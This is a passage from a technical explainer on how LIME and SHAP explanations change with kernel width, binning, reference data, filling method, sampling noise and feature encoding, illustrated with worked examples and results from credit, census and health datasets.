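A user who wants slopes can turn the bins off. LIME then draws each feature from a normal distribution, centred by default on the feature's average in the training data rather than on the explained row. *LIME*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, calls this centring problematic, but notes that it makes the outputs more likely to vary enough for LIME to learn something. With or without bins, LIME draws the features independently, so many of the rows it generates are off-data queries.

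The default neighbourhood is also much wider than the word "local" suggests. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, give the weight of a row as $\exp(-k/2\nu^2)$, where $k$ is the number of features that fall in a different bin from the applicant's and $\nu$ is the kernel width. With $d$ features and the default $\nu = 0.75\sqrt{d}$, a row that differs from the applicant in every feature still gets a weight of

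$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{d}{2 \times 0.75^2 \times d}\right) \approx 0.41$$

against 1 for a row that matches in every feature.

### How the width reverses the answer

One feature without bins is enough to show the effect. Let the model be $f(x) = x^3 - x$ and let LIME explain its output at $x = 0$. The curve falls as it passes through 0, where its gradient is −1, but it rises on both sides once $x$ is more than about 0.58 away. Suppose that the weighted points follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. The slope of the fitted line is then

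$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[x f(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x^4] - \mathbb{E}[x^2]}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]} = \frac{3s^4 - s^2}{s^2} = 3s^2 - 1$$

The slope is −0.73 at $s = 0.3$ and +2 at $s = 1$, and it changes sign at $s = 1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$. Two analysts using different widths could therefore report opposite effects of $x$ on the output without either making a mistake. Someone deciding whether to change $x$ a little needs the narrow fit, while the wide one describes the trend across most of the data.

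The spread $s$ depends on both the kernel width and the sampling distribution. If LIME draws points from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and weights them by $\exp(-x^2/2\nu^2)$, then $s^2 = \nu^2/(1+\nu^2)$. The default width for one feature, 0.75, gives $s = 0.6$ and a slope of 0.08, so a user who kept the default would conclude that $x$ hardly matters.

The effect of a given width also depends on the kernel formula. The original LIME paper writes the kernel as $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, without the factor of 2 in the denominator, and setting $\sigma$ to the same 0.75 gives a slope of −0.34. Sources also differ on the default width. The LIME package's documentation gives $0.75\sqrt{d}$, while Garreau and von Luxburg give $\sqrt{0.75d}$. Kopper, in *LIME and Neighborhood*, reports that the R version uses $\sqrt{d}$.

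Kopper found a similar reversal with a trained model, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) fitted to simulated data with a wave-shaped pattern. At one point LIME's slope was −4.5 with a width of 0.08 and averaged +0.64 with a width of 2. Unless the width was very small, it barely mattered when the model was linear, because a straight line has the same slope at every scale.

In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) give the clearest measurement on real data. They used German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features each. They trained a random forest on 80 per cent of the data and ran LIME on the rest, first with the width set to the median distance between pairs of data points, a common rule of thumb, and then with half that width. Halving the width changed the sign of 20 per cent of the coefficients.

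Some of those sign changes are probably noise. A coefficient whose true value is zero will change sign between two independent runs about half the time, so if 40 per cent of the coefficients were truly zero, reruns at a single width would produce the whole 20 per cent. Amoukou and Brunel give no figure for such reruns. Sign changes matter most for large coefficients, which the overall percentage doesn't separate from small ones.

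### The number of bins

With the bins on, Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the width has no effect on the coefficients of a linear model. The number of bins does. If the model multiplies a feature by $\lambda$, the feature's LIME coefficient is

$$\lambda \times (\text{mean of the explained bin} - \text{average of the other bins' means})$$

If a feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10 and a person's value is 1, then with four bins that value falls in the bin from 0 to 5, whose mean is 2.5. The means of the other bins are −7.5, −2.5 and 7.5, which average −0.83, so the coefficient is $3.33\lambda$. With five bins, the value falls in the bin from −2 to 2, whose mean is 0. The other four means also average 0, so the coefficient is 0 for any $\lambda$. Garreau and von Luxburg ran this experiment with ten features, and all ten coefficients dropped to nearly zero when the number of bins rose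 from four to five.

With four bins, a person with a value of −1 falls in the bin from −5 to 0 and gets $-3.33\lambda$, the opposite of what the person at 1 gets, although the model treats the two almost alike. Conversely, two people who share every bin get the same explanation apart from sampling noise, even if the model gives them quite different scores.

For non-linear models, the width matters even when LIME sorts feature values into bins. Garreau and von Luxburg show that a coefficient changes sign as the width grows, for a smooth non-linear model trained on wine measurements.

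### Sampling error

All of these effects would remain with unlimited artificial rows, but with a limited number, the coefficients also vary by chance. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analyse a simplified LIME applied to linear models in an earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer*, and prove that this error is, with high probability, at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of rows. Sampled Shapley values become more precise at the same rate.

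The same paper shows that the width behaves differently. For the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$, LIME with 10,000 rows and a width of 1 gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53 the second coefficient disappeared, although the model uses both features equally. More rows would only have made LIME more certain of the zero. (This particular failure depends on the simplified version, which measures distance on the raw values and not on the bins.)

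For the cubic, changing $s$ can affect the fitted slope much more than resampling does. At $s = 1$ with equal weights, the slope's standard deviation between runs is about $\sqrt{42/n}$, which is 0.09 for 5,000 points and 0.05 for 20,000. Reducing $s$ from 1 to 0.3 changes the slope by 2.73.

How much LIME varies between runs depends on the number of rows and on which part of the explanation the user reads. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) explained a random forest's predictions for 120 people from UCI Adult, a census dataset, five times each, using 12 features and 5,000 rows, with binning turned off. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.944. With 12 features, that is about the effect of swapping two pairs of features, each pair two ranks apart. The median top-3 overlap was 1, meaning both runs had the same top three features, so the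 reordering was mostly further down the list.

*S-LIME* (2021) used fewer rows and found less agreement between runs. It ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, with 1,000 rows per run, and each time kept the five features ranked highest by a selection procedure. Only three features appeared consistently. Selection makes small errors more visible, because a slight change in score can drop a feature near the cut-off from the list. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) raised the number of rows from 100 to 5,000 for four kinds of model on a diabetes dataset and found that variance fell, as the theory predicts.

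Narrow kernels often make the error worse, since few rows lie close enough to get much weight. Kopper fitted 100 LIME models at each of several widths and found very large variation below a width of about 0.1. *GLIME* (2023) likewise found that at small widths LIME became more stable when it gave every row the same weight, though equal weights also remove the neighbourhood. The LIME variants that *GLIME* proposes gave stable explanations with only 200 to 400 samples.

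Regularisation adds another distortion at narrow widths. LIME's ridge regression, with penalty $\lambda$, multiplies the slope of a single centred feature by $W/(W+\lambda)$, where $W$ is the weighted sum of the squared feature values. For the cubic with 5,000 points drawn from a standard normal distribution, $W$ is about $5{,}000\,s^3$. At $s = 0.3$ this is 135, and the default penalty of 1 makes almost no difference. At $s = 0.05$ it is 0.6, and the slope shrinks from −0.99 to −0.38, which a user could mistake for a weak effect. In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) argue that LIME doesn't need the penalty, because ridge regression helps with noisy data and LIME's data has no noise, since every output comes straight from the model.

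### Rules for choosing the width

Three proposals for choosing the width differ. Kopper suggests the smallest width that gives stable coefficients, to stay as local as possible. Visani and colleagues take the largest width at which the linear fit is still good enough. Garreau and von Luxburg generally recommend large widths and consider the default satisfactory, because at small widths coefficients vanish and signs tend to change.

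More rows make narrow fits more stable, so under Kopper's rule an analyst with more computing time would end up with a smaller width and, on the cubic, perhaps a coefficient of the opposite sign. The number of rows should affect only the accuracy of the estimate, but it would then also help determine what LIME estimates.

*OptiLIME* gives the most fully worked-out rule for choosing the width. The user sets a target for $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the weighted linear fit accounts for, and an automatic search finds the width that meets it. Visani and colleagues reason that a wider neighbourhood makes the coefficients more stable but the fit worse, so the largest width with an acceptable fit gives the most stable coefficients. In support, they cite Taylor's theorem, by which a smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough region, and show that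 $R^2$ falls steadily as the width increases in a one-feature example.

It doesn't always fall steadily. For the cubic,

$$R^2 = \frac{(3s^2-1)^2}{15s^4 - 6s^2 + 1}$$

which is 0.92 at $s = 0.3$, drops to 0 at $s = 0.58$ and climbs back to 0.40 at $s = 1$. A target of 0.9 works well here, selecting $s = 0.31$ and a slope of −0.71. A target of 0.5 has two solutions if the sampled points spread widely enough: $s = 0.43$ with a slope of −0.45, and $s = 1.35$ with a slope of +4.45. The search would score them equally. Targets that low are not far-fetched, since the median $R^2$ of Patel's LIME fits was 0.545.

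The smoothness assumption is also doubtful for the models people often explain with LIME. Decision trees produce step functions, which are flat except for sudden jumps. Visani and colleagues themselves applied the rule to a boosted-tree model (a sum of many small trees) that predicts the risk of death from 79 features. With a target of 0.9, one more year of age added 3.56 points of risk for a 65-year-old and 0.79 for a 49-year-old. The search gave a somewhat larger width for the older person, so the gap between the coefficients may partly reflect the different neighbourhoods.

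Another approach is to look for explanations that depend little on the width. *BayLIME* (2020) measures how fast the coefficients change as the width varies within a range, though the user must first choose the range. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) proposes a method that gives stable attributions across two widths, with smaller attributions where the model changes rapidly. This protects the user from reading too much into one width, but a small attribution can then mean either that the feature has little effect or that its effect differs between the two neighbourhoods.

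None of these rules has become standard. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) reports that there is no widely accepted criterion for choosing the width or the number of bins when the true structure is unknown, and *Green LIME* (2025) describes the width as still under discussion. In *LIME*, Molnar advises trying several widths and seeing whether the explanations make sense, and regrets that he can offer nothing better. An analyst who follows this advice will tend to keep the explanation that matches what they already believed about the model.

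## Reference data and repeated runs in SHAP

SHAP users must choose reference data rather than a neighbourhood width. SHAP fills in missing features with values from this data, so the choice determines whom the applicant is compared with. In the simplest case, described in the SHAP software library's documentation, the reference data is all zeros and missing features are set to zero.

Users normally supply many rows. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, prove that each SHAP score is then an average of simpler ones. Let $\phi_i(x, r)$ be the Shapley value of feature $i$ when a single row $r$ supplies every missing value. These values divide up the difference $f(x) - f(r)$ between the applicant's output and one other person's. For a reference set $R$,

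$$\phi_i(x, R) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\phi_i(x, r)$$

The result holds if SHAP draws missing values independently of the known ones, as Kernel SHAP does. Each row of reference data adds one comparison to the average, so changing the rows changes which comparisons are averaged. Merrick and Taly want the person who receives the explanation to choose references that suit their question. If a student asks why grading software gave an essay a B+, the software should compare it with essays that got an A−, not with all the essays.

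Averaging can also hide a feature's influence. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction that people would rent 210 bicycles in a certain hour. The time of day got an average score of only 3 rentals, yet it had the largest score in over 60 per cent of the individual comparisons. Its positive and negative scores nearly cancelled out.

### How group membership can drop out

Suppose that a bank's model is $f = 0.3 \times \text{income} + 2 \times \text{group}$, where group is 0 or 1. An applicant has an income of 3 and belongs to group 0, so the output is 0.9. As with the two loan letters, each score is the weight times the gap between the applicant's value and the reference mean. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, note that this formula also holds for correlated features, provided that SHAP fills in missing values independently. If half the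 applicants belong to each group, the scores are:

| Reference data | Mean income | Mean group | Mean output | Income score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| Group 0 only | 4 | 0 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Group 1 only | 6 | 1 | 3.8 | −0.9 | −2.0 |

Group membership is the main reason for the low output when the reference data includes everyone. It gets a score of zero when the reference data includes only group 0, although the model gives every member of group 0 two points less than a member of group 1 with the same income. The first row is the average of the other two, as Merrick and Taly's result requires.

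The score is zero for any model, not just a linear one, if every reference row has the same group value as the applicant, because replacing one value with the other changes nothing. A bank could use this to report, correctly, that group membership contributed nothing relative to the reference data. If the bank also disclosed the model's mean output on the reference data, the applicant could see that it was 1.2 and not the overall mean of 2.5.

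Bordt and colleagues show the same effect in a figure with two groups, which they suggest thinking of as men and women applying for credit. They explain the output for one member of Group 1, first using only Group 1 as the reference data and then using both groups. Switching the reference data moves almost all of the attribution from one feature to the other. They conclude that whoever picks the reference data can effectively decide which feature appears relevant, and that in lending there are no clear criteria for picking that data.

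Comparing people only within their group can be sensible, though. In *Do not explain without context*, Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021) explained a model's prediction of the market value of a goalkeeper who scored 82 for reflexes. When he was compared with all players, his reflexes were the most important feature and raised the prediction. They raised it less when he was compared with other goalkeepers, and lowered it when he was compared with the most valuable goalkeepers, who have even better reflexes. Someone advising him on how to improve needs the last comparison. Leaving out one group is much harder to justify for loans, because applicants from both groups compete for the same loans, whereas a goalkeeper competes with other goalkeepers for a place in the team.

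### Which people to compare with

Woźnica and colleagues also explained a model's prediction of default risk for one borrower in the public dataset Give Me Some Credit. The borrower had defaulted, but the model's prediction was close to the median. Monthly income was the most important feature when the reference data included all borrowers or only those who repaid. Past late payments and the share of available credit in use mattered more when the reference data included only borrowers who defaulted.

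The score for credit use also changed sign. It was positive when the person was compared with all borrowers or with those who repaid, but negative when compared with those who defaulted. This is probably because the person used more credit than most people who repay and less than most who default. The results for all borrowers and for those who repaid were similar because most borrowers repay.

Woźnica and colleagues recommend using the people who defaulted as the reference data here, because the bank would want to know why the model had not given this borrower a higher risk. A rejected applicant would ask a different question. Merrick and Taly explained the rejection of a high-income borrower whose predicted default risk was 0.28, compared with an average of 0.14 for all applicants and 0.05 for those the model accepted. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest score against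 both groups, at 0.10 and 0.11. Credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each scored 0.00 against all applicants, but 0.02 to 0.03 against accepted applicants.

The 95 per cent confidence intervals were narrower than ±0.001, so chance does not account for the difference. A rejection letter with a single reason would have been the same with either set of reference data. Comparing the applicant with accepted applicants would have added three reasons to a longer list, all of which the applicant could check or try to change.

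Reference people who resemble the applicant leave little to explain. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) finds that reference data centred on the explained input gives non-zero scores only for strongly curved or symmetric functions. Even ordinary reference data can contain many people similar to the one being explained. When Merrick and Taly explained a prediction of low income, 55 per cent of the reference people were similar enough that every feature scored close to zero.

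Artificial references can cause the opposite problem. Merrick and Taly also drew each feature's value uniformly from its possible range. Capital gains then got a score of −0.79, compared with −0.03 when they used the actual data. The person had no capital gains, like more than 90 per cent of the people in the dataset. Nearly every artificial reference had some, so the explanation compared this person with people who are rare in the data.

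*RelShap* (2026) states that the choice of reference data has a negligible effect when the distributions match. It compares using the training data with using the full dataset, and these are samples of roughly the same population. The claim is reasonable in that case, but it doesn't apply to a choice between all applicants and accepted applicants, because accepted applicants differ systematically from the full pool.

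A party that wants a particular result may also choose individual rows of the reference data. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) found that this could cut a sensitive feature's score by up to 90 per cent without being detected by the tests they applied.

### What a missing feature could have been

Even with the same reference data, the user must still choose between independent filling, which researchers call *interventional*, and *conditional* filling, which uses people who share the applicant's known values. If $x_S$ stands for the known features and $r_{\bar S}$ for the values of the others in a reference row, then

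$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{r}\bigl[f(x_S, r_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

In the bank example, members of group 1 earn more on average, so income carries information about group. Suppose that only one in ten applicants with an income of 3 belongs to group 1. With everyone as the reference data, the expected outputs are:

| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
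|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Income | 0.9 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.9 | 0.9 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.1 |
| Group | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

For income, averaging the conditional changes over the two orders gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1.1 - 2.5) + (0.9 - 1.2)\bigr] = -0.85$$

and for group it gives −0.75. The interventional scores are −0.6 and −1.0, so the main reason changes from group to income. Both pairs of scores add up to −1.6.

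The conditional approach can also give credit to a feature the model never uses. If the bank's model were just $0.3 \times \text{income}$, group would still get a conditional score of −0.15, because knowing the group changes what an analyst expects the income to be. Chen and colleagues found this in health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. Body mass index was not an input, but it got a substantial conditional score because it is correlated with the inputs. Including it in the explanation also lowered the scores of the other features.

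Conditional scores can help or hinder a search for discrimination. Chen and colleagues point out that they can reveal when a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature that its developers left out. But they can also make an openly discriminatory model look fairer. Merrick and Taly describe a removal company's hiring model that recommends all men and no women, whatever their lifting ability. For a man who lifts well, the conditional approach gives 0.05 each to being male and to lifting ability. The interventional approach gives 0.10 to being male and 0 to lifting ability, which correctly describes the model.

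Chen and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on whether the analyst wants to explain the model or the world that produced the data. For explaining the model, they ran a test on a model that predicts loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by their scores, then set up to ten of them to their average values, one at a time, in that order. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much more than following the conditional one. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional score is the change in output from setting a feature to its average. The test still shows that an applicant who follows a conditional explanation may change features that make no difference to the model.

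For the second purpose, they used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Ranking the genes by conditional SHAP scores identified more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional scores. The model had used only some genes from each correlated group, and the conditional scores also gave credit to the others.

The interventional approach better suits a loan applicant who wants to know how the bank's model reached its decision, even though it queries the model on inputs unlike the data. The conditional approach also requires the analyst to choose how to estimate which values occur together. Chen and colleagues assumed a normal distribution for their linear models, and other methods make different assumptions.

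### Drawing the reference rows at random

The chosen population often has too many rows to use them all. To explain one output, Kernel SHAP combines every sampled subset of features with every reference row and runs the model on each combination. With 1,024 subsets and 100 rows, this takes 102,400 runs. Users therefore often draw about 100 rows at random, and at the time of Merrick and Taly's paper, the official software displayed a warning if given more than that.

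If the population stays the same, the number of rows only affects accuracy. The average of $N$ comparisons with standard deviation $s$ has a 95 per cent confidence interval of

$$\bar\phi_i \pm \frac{1.96\, s}{\sqrt N}$$

For the bicycle prediction, the time of day had a score of −10 when calculated with 100 rows, with an interval from −36 to 15. The score for whether it was a working day was 8, with an interval from −1 to 12. Both intervals included zero, so the sign of each score was uncertain. With the full test set, the intervals narrowed to between 0 and 5.1 for the time of day and between 0.6 and 2.0 for the working day.

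*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that larger reference sets gave more stable scores and rankings for deep learning models, and recommended using as many rows as possible. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) drew the reference data ten times for time-series models and found that Kernel SHAP was the most sensitive of six methods. The test used only one input from each of four datasets, so it is weak evidence about how large the effect usually is.

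### How often the main reasons change

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much explanations vary when someone repeats the whole procedure. They define multiplicity through a pair of independent runs, $\phi$ and $\phi'$, for the same person. If $\delta$ measures how different the two are, multiplicity is present when

$$\Pr\bigl[\delta(\phi, \phi') > \tau\bigr] \ge \alpha$$

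The left side is the pair-exceedance probability, or how often two runs differ by more than a threshold $\tau$. The researchers ran each explanation five times, which gives ten pairs per person, and averaged the results over everyone tested. They did not pick a value of $\alpha$, so their percentages measure how often runs disagree, not which individual explanations are unstable.

They used separate seeds for training the model and for the explanation, so they could retrain the model while keeping the explanation settings fixed, or redraw the reference rows while keeping the model fixed. They tested decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and two kinds of neural network on four datasets, with 100 reference rows in the main experiments.

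The table gives results for the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. The researchers kept the model fixed and drew the reference rows at random.

| Dataset | People tested | Features | Pairs with a different top feature | People whose top feature changed at least once in five runs | Pairs with a different top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 16 | 4.4% | 8.1% | 28% |
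| Diabetes | 79 | 8 | 5.9% | 11.4% | 30% |
| ACS Income | 9,192 | 8 | not reported | not reported | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 10 | 42.9% | 67.7% | 49% |

On German Credit and Diabetes, the top feature was usually stable and most changes were further down the list. On Give Me Some Credit, two thirds of people would have received more than one main reason if the bank had run SHAP five times. The explanations were unreliable for naming a single reason, but they still contained information, since two unrelated rankings of ten features would have different top features 90 per cent of the time. The table shows the model with the highest top-three disagreement on each dataset, so the figures are not typical of all five models.

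Hwang and colleagues report the full range of scores for one German Credit applicant, to whom the model gave a 94 per cent probability of being a bad risk:

| Feature | Lowest and highest score | Best and worst rank | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 5 |
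| Credit history | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 of 5 |

For one applicant, the top three features in one run were credit amount, existing credits and loan duration, while in another they were savings, checking account and credit history. This applicant is an extreme case. For the median applicant in the dataset, three features each ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

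### What the random yardsticks add

Hwang and colleagues judged whether a difference was large by comparing it with differences between randomly generated explanations. For the size of the scores, they generated vectors that divide a total of 0.4 among the features. For rankings, they used the Mallows model, which starts from a central ranking and gives every other ranking a probability proportional to $q^m$, where $m$ is the number of feature pairs in the opposite order. They tried $q$ = 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 because values near 0.4 matched the variation they saw. They used the lowest average distance as the threshold.

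These yardsticks add little. If two runs differ in one of their top three features, the distance between the lists is 0.5 on the paper's measure, already above the threshold. The percentages are therefore just the share of pairs with different top threes, as stated in the paper's appendix.

The threshold for the size of scores has the opposite weakness. Almost no pairs exceeded it, but that is weak evidence that the scores were stable. For Give Me Some Credit, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.125, while explanations from 100 random rows differed from the full-data explanation by only 0.006 to 0.010 on average, so scores could vary by several times that amount and still pass. The features' scores were probably close enough together for small changes to reorder them.

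### Retraining, confidence and more rows

On the two small datasets, retraining the model generally changed explanations more than redrawing the reference rows did, but on the two large ones, redrawing the rows had more effect. More training data probably makes retrained models more alike, while 100 reference rows are a small sample for a dataset of any size.

Hwang and colleagues compared explanations of confident predictions (probability of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1) with those of uncertain predictions (between 0.4 and 0.6). Explanations of uncertain predictions generally varied more, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, several models had less stable feature rankings for confident predictions. Only 6.7 per cent of people in the dataset had serious payment problems, so many of the confident predictions were probably of low risk, with small feature scores that were easy to reorder.

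Using more reference rows made the top three features more consistent. For the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with different top three features fell from 49 to 19 per cent when the number of rows rose from 100 to 1,600. Explaining the 9,000 test cases once with 100 rows took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. If time grows in proportion to the number of rows, 1,600 rows would take about 16 days.

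Using more reference rows removes the noise from choosing those rows, but not the noise from sampling feature subsets. On Diabetes, disagreement practically disappeared when the researchers used all 313 training rows. On German Credit, it remained at roughly 9 to 13 per cent for the neural networks even with all 790. German Credit has 16 features and therefore 65,536 possible subsets. The software sampled at most 1,024 of them, and the seed did not fully control this sampling. The German Credit results in the main experiment therefore contain both kinds of noise.

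Explanations were even less stable with many features. On a dataset of heart patients with 278 features, the top feature differed in 34 to 38 per cent of pairs of runs, and the top three differed in 78 to 84 per cent. The researchers limited each explanation to ten features with non-zero scores, which is now the default in the SHAP library.

Conditional filling did not remove the problem either. On Diabetes, the top feature differed in 5.2 and 5.8 per cent of pairs for two neural networks, compared with 7.1 and 9.0 per cent for interventional SHAP. The two procedures used different sampling budgets, so the improvement may not be due to the conditioning.

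### Stable references that change the answer

Better sampling might give stable explanations without more rows. Hwang and colleagues tested a method called compress then explain, which selects rows that together resemble the full dataset. On Give Me Some Credit it reduced the share of pairs with different top features from 42.9 to 32.0 per cent, but on the two smaller datasets it produced slightly more disagreement than random sampling did.

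K-Means, which the SHAP documentation suggests for larger problems, made the explanations much more stable. It divides the reference data into clusters and replaces each cluster with its average, rounding each feature to the nearest observed value. The result may therefore not match any real person.

Replacing the reference data with representatives hardly matters for a linear model, because only the mean of the data affects the SHAP scores. For other models, the output for an average person can differ from the average output. Suppose that a model adds 1 to an applicant's risk score if their debt exceeds €10,000, and that three of four reference people owe nothing and the fourth owes €20,000. Their average output is 0.25, so debt gets a SHAP score of 0.75 for an applicant who owes €12,000. If one representative with the average debt of €5,000 replaces the four people, the reference output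 is 0 and the SHAP score for debt rises to 1. If another feature has a SHAP score of 0.8 in both cases, the switch to the representative makes debt the main reason for the applicant's risk score instead of that feature. Repeated runs would not reveal this difference, because each set of reference data gives the same SHAP scores every time.

Hwang and colleagues compared explanations based on each kind of sample with explanations based on all the training data. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those in the full-data explanation in 6 per cent of cases with random rows, 16 per cent with compress then explain and 89 per cent with K-Means. Across all five models, the K-Means figure ranged from 78 to 90 per cent. The decision tree gives the cleanest comparison because some of the neural networks had slightly different outputs in the two sets of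 runs.

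## How feature encoding changes an explanation

SHAP and LIME score the columns of a table, which someone has to prepare first. A lender can record age in years or in bands, for example, and banding is routine in credit scoring. Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, show a scorecard that gives −4 points for a monthly income of up to 3,000, −3 for the band up to 5,000 and 5 for the highest incomes.

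Researchers code race in even more ways. The American Community Survey, a large US census survey, has nine codes for race, which *Retiring Adult* (2021) lists for the prediction tasks it builds from the survey. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) keeps only the four largest groups, and *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) reduces the column to White and non-White. *ABCFair* (2024) merges the smaller groups so that each has enough people for reliable statistics. All of these choices are defensible, but each would give an explanation method a different version of race to score.

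### Changes of units

Recording age in months instead of years shouldn't change an explanation. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel, 2021) proves that Shapley values stay the same under any smooth one-to-one conversion of a feature, as long as the converted model gives the same outputs. This holds because the conversion applies to the reference data as well as the applicant's data.

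When features are recoded, a baseline fixed at zero can come to represent a different input. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then made a second network for the same images coded from −1 to 0, and adjusted its constants so that both networks gave identical predictions. The plain gradient was the same for both, but Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline produced different heatmaps, because zero means black in the first coding and white in the second. The heatmaps matched when the baseline was the darkest pixel value in each coding.

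Multiplying the gradient by the input fails for the same reason. If a pixel has a gradient of 1 and a brightness of 0.8, its score is 0.8 in the first coding and −0.2 in the second.

### One feature in several columns

Many models accept only numbers, so analysts often use *one-hot encoding*, which gives each category its own column of zeros and ones. Housing might become two columns, "owns" and "rents". SHAP then treats these columns as two players in the game, although they describe one fact about the applicant.

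Suppose housing is encoded as two columns, "owns" and "rents", and a model outputs 1 if income is high, "owns" is 1 and "rents" is 0, and 0 otherwise. When SHAP compares a high-income owner with a low-income renter, all three columns must change before the output rises, so each gets ⅓ of the credit and housing gets ⅔ in total. If SHAP treats housing as a single feature, housing and income get ½ each. The condition on "rents" is redundant for real people, but the column still gets credit because SHAP also queries the model on applicants who both own and rent, or do neither.

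Adding up the column scores therefore doesn't generally give the score of the original feature, though it does if the model simply adds up the columns' effects. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls the practice "a common misconception". Amoukou and colleagues compared the two calculations for 5,000 people in the UCI Adult census data, using a random forest with four categorical features. The two calculations put the features in a different order in 10 per cent of cases. In their study of repeated SHAP runs, Hwang and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring each categorical feature as a whole.

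### Values merged into bands

Grouping values into bands discards information, so it can change an explanation even when the feature stays in one column. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with four invented people. Ann is 30, Bob and Dan are 40, and Cat is 50. Ann's age is unusually low, but if a lender sorts ages into "under 50" and "50 and above", she shares a band with Bob and Dan and looks typical.

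Suppose the model adds one point per year of age, and the four people serve as the reference data. Their average age is 40, so Ann's age gets a score of 30 − 40 = −10. Replacing each age with the median of its band, which is 40 for the lower band and 50 for the upper one, raises the average to 42.5 and shrinks Ann's score to 40 − 42.5 = −2.5. If her education has a score of −5 in both cases, the main reason for her low output changes from age to education.

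Bob's score moves the other way, from 0 to −2.5, so banding doesn't always make a feature look less important. Banding also raises Ann's output by ten points, because the model now receives an age of 40 for her. The second explanation applies to that higher output, so a lender that attached it to the original decision would be explaining the wrong output.

Hwang and colleagues measured the effect on two ACS datasets from Virginia. ACS Income (46,144 people, 8 features) is for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, and ACS Public Coverage (25,524 people, 16 features) is for predicting whether someone has public health insurance. They trained a new model for each encoding using XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.

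One experiment on the ACS Income dataset divided age into bands of equal width or bands with roughly equal numbers of people. With more bands, age had a higher average importance score and was the top feature for more people. With 5 or 10 bands, its rank moved by as many as 20 places for some people compared with unbanded age. Where age had been the most important feature before banding, it often fell by three to five places.

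Some of this change in the explanation correctly reflects a change in the model. A model trained on two age bands can't distinguish a 30-year-old from a 49-year-old if both fall in the lower band, so it relies less on age. But the researchers also give an example with a fixed model, in which age fell from first place to fifth for one person after they grouped ages into 12 bands.

Race was first encoded as four categories (White, Black, Asian and other), which were then merged in various ways. On ACS Income, separating any one group from everyone else lowered race's average score. But the average could hide a stronger effect on a few people. When the categories were Asian and everyone else, race was the top feature for far fewer people, but its average score among those people was higher than before the merge.

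On ACS Public Coverage, merging White and Black people into one category brought race's score close to zero. Hwang and colleagues suspect that being White is a strong signal for the model and that merging dilutes it. The size of the merged group probably matters too. White and Black residents make up most of Virginia's population, so after the merger most reference people have the same race value as a White or Black applicant, and comparisons with them add nothing to race's score. We therefore can't tell from the near-zero score whether the original model treated White and Black applicants alike.

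Hwang and colleagues also found that bands chosen for the purpose could reduce a protected feature's apparent importance with little effect on predictions.

*Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) says that the choice of band boundaries biases an explanation, just as the choice of superpixels does for an image. It recommends placing boundaries where the model's output changes near the person whose prediction is being explained. LIME's default quantile boundaries depend only on how many people have each value.

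### Banding in front of an unchanged model

An analyst can leave a trained model $f$ unchanged and put a step $q$ in front of it that replaces each age with its band's representative value. Patel shows that this changes both the input Kernel SHAP explains and the reference data it compares that input against, not only how the explanation represents age.

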